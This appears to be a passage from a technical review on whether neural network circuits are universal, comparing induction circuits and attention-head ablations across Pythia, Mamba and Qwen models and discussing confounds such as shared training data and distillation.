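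The small gap between 0.76 and 0.74 may slightly understate the effect of architecture, because each Pythia feature had twice as many candidate matches in Mamba's 24 layers as in the other Pythia model's 12. With more candidates, the best match is more likely to have a high correlation.

Many of the closest matches were also simple features that respond to one particular token. Any model has to represent the current token, and these two split text into tokens in the same way, so such matches reveal little about how the models process text. Features with more complex meanings tended to have lower correlations, between models as well as between seeds. A low correlation doesn't necessarily mean that the features differ, because two features can respond to the same theme but be strongest on different examples.

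### An induction circuit without attention heads

Similar features don't guarantee similar circuits. Two models could both represent that a name is repeated, but compute this differently or use it for different purposes. Wang, Ge and colleagues therefore also traced how Mamba completes the pattern A B … A.

They used path patching with prompts in which a different token followed the first A. Among the states just before the second A, the one in layer 17 had by far the largest effect on the answer. They then traced where this state got its information:

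1. At the token after B, the convolution in layer 17 combines information about A and B.
2. The layer adds this information to its state.
3. When A appears again, the model uses it to retrieve B from the state.

The usual transformer circuit records at token B that token A came before it. Mamba stores the pair one token later, which the group calls an "off-by-one" pattern. Their preliminary analysis of indirect object identification (IOI) showed signs of the same delay. Mamba could in principle store the information immediately, and they don't know why it doesn't.

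The group concludes that Mamba and transformers use the same induction algorithm. That is reasonable if "algorithm" means storing which token followed A and looking it up later. In some ways, Mamba's version is closer to the standard transformer circuit than GPT-2's position-based mechanism is. But the comparison is qualitative and covers only one simple behaviour, and the group acknowledges that it didn't measure how similar the two circuits are.

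### When attention heads share keys and values

In ordinary multi-head attention, each head computes its own queries, keys and values. Many newer transformers use grouped-query attention, where several query heads share the same keys and values to save memory. Qwen2.5 1.5B, for example, has 12 query heads per layer but only two sets of keys and values, so six query heads share each set.

Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, compared three Qwen2.5 models with three Pythia models, which use ordinary attention. He ablated heads cumulatively, starting with the most important, until the model had lost 80% of its performance on a task. The table's results for factual recall are based on facts that all three models in the family can recall.

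| Model | IOI | Repeated random tokens | Factual recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | more than 20 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

Venkatesh argues that grouped-query attention concentrates circuits in a few heads, which could make large models easier to study than their size suggests. But the ablation counts may not be comparable between Qwen and Pythia, because ablating a shared set of keys and values disrupts every query head that uses it. One ablation in Qwen can therefore affect as many query heads as six or seven in Pythia. The paper also gives inconsistent counts for factual recall in Qwen2.5 0.5B, with eight ablations in the text and one in the table.

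In the two larger Qwen models, the most important head for both IOI and factual recall was in layer 0. Ablating a head that early could corrupt the input to every later layer and break almost any task. Venkatesh showed that ablating a random middle-layer head did no harm, but a better control would be to test the layer-0 ablation on an unrelated task. Without that control, it's unclear whether he found two concentrated circuits or one part that the whole model needs.

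Besides their attention mechanism, the two families differ in their data, tokenizer and training recipe, as Venkatesh admits, and he used different prompt formats for factual recall. Bhardia's results are another reason to doubt the explanation. Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B also use grouped-query attention, yet Bhardia's group found no small set of heads responsible for comparing numbers in either model.

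*Through the Bottleneck* (2026) studied multi-head latent attention, a different way of sharing in which all the heads in a layer get their keys and values from one compressed vector. It found five induction heads, all in layer 12, and previous-token heads in layers 1 to 5. The paper hypothesizes that the shared vector encourages induction heads to form in the same layer, but its scores come from passages of short stories instead of repeated random tokens. Training again from other seeds would show whether the induction heads reliably form in one layer.

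### Other reasons why models agree

Models can resemble each other because they had similar training, not because a task has only one natural solution. The Pythia models were trained on the same text in the same order. Pythia and Mamba shared a dataset and tokenizer, so their similarity shows that a feature can appear in different architectures, but not that it would appear in models trained on different data. Models from different developers may also share much of their training text, and outsiders may not know how much.

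Distillation could also lead models to share some features, because it trains one model to reproduce another's predictions, often including the probabilities of wrong answers. However, a model can match another's predictions without using the same circuits. Pruning creates a more direct link because the smaller model starts with weights from the larger one. Two models distilled or pruned from the same parent therefore shouldn't count as independent evidence for universality.

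Zhang's group found similar IOI roles in GPT-2 small and the Chinese model CPM-distilled, and shared training text can't explain the similarity. The two models' shared architecture could explain it, but not the result for Mamba, which has a different architecture. Successor heads appear in several model families, which also suggests a cause more general than one developer's training method.

How researchers search can also make models look more alike. Tigges's group tested for roles that others had already described in GPT-2, so it was more likely to recognise those roles than discover new ones. The group's ratios help because they measure how much of the effect comes from heads that don't fit any known role.

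The choice of test can also make similar circuits look different. *CircuitKIT* (2026), which describes software tools for finding and testing circuits, applied one search method to two tasks in each of six models from different families. On a patching test, all 12 circuits recovered at least 91% of the model's performance. When the researchers kept only the circuit and set everything else to zero, the scores for IOI ranged from 0.24 in Gemma 2 2B to 1.00 in Microsoft's Phi-2. Someone who used only the second test would conclude that the search had failed in Gemma, even though the circuits looked equally good on the first.

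To separate these explanations, researchers would need to train models that differ in one respect at a time. Venkatesh proposes training matched models with and without grouped-query attention. The same approach would work for tokenizers, training text and distillation, although it would be expensive for large models. Tigges's circuit comparisons stop at 2.8 billion parameters and Bhardia's at 9 billion, while the models in the Mamba comparison have fewer than 200 million. These studies don't test whether their findings extend to the much larger open-weight models of 2026, or to tasks that only those larger models can do.
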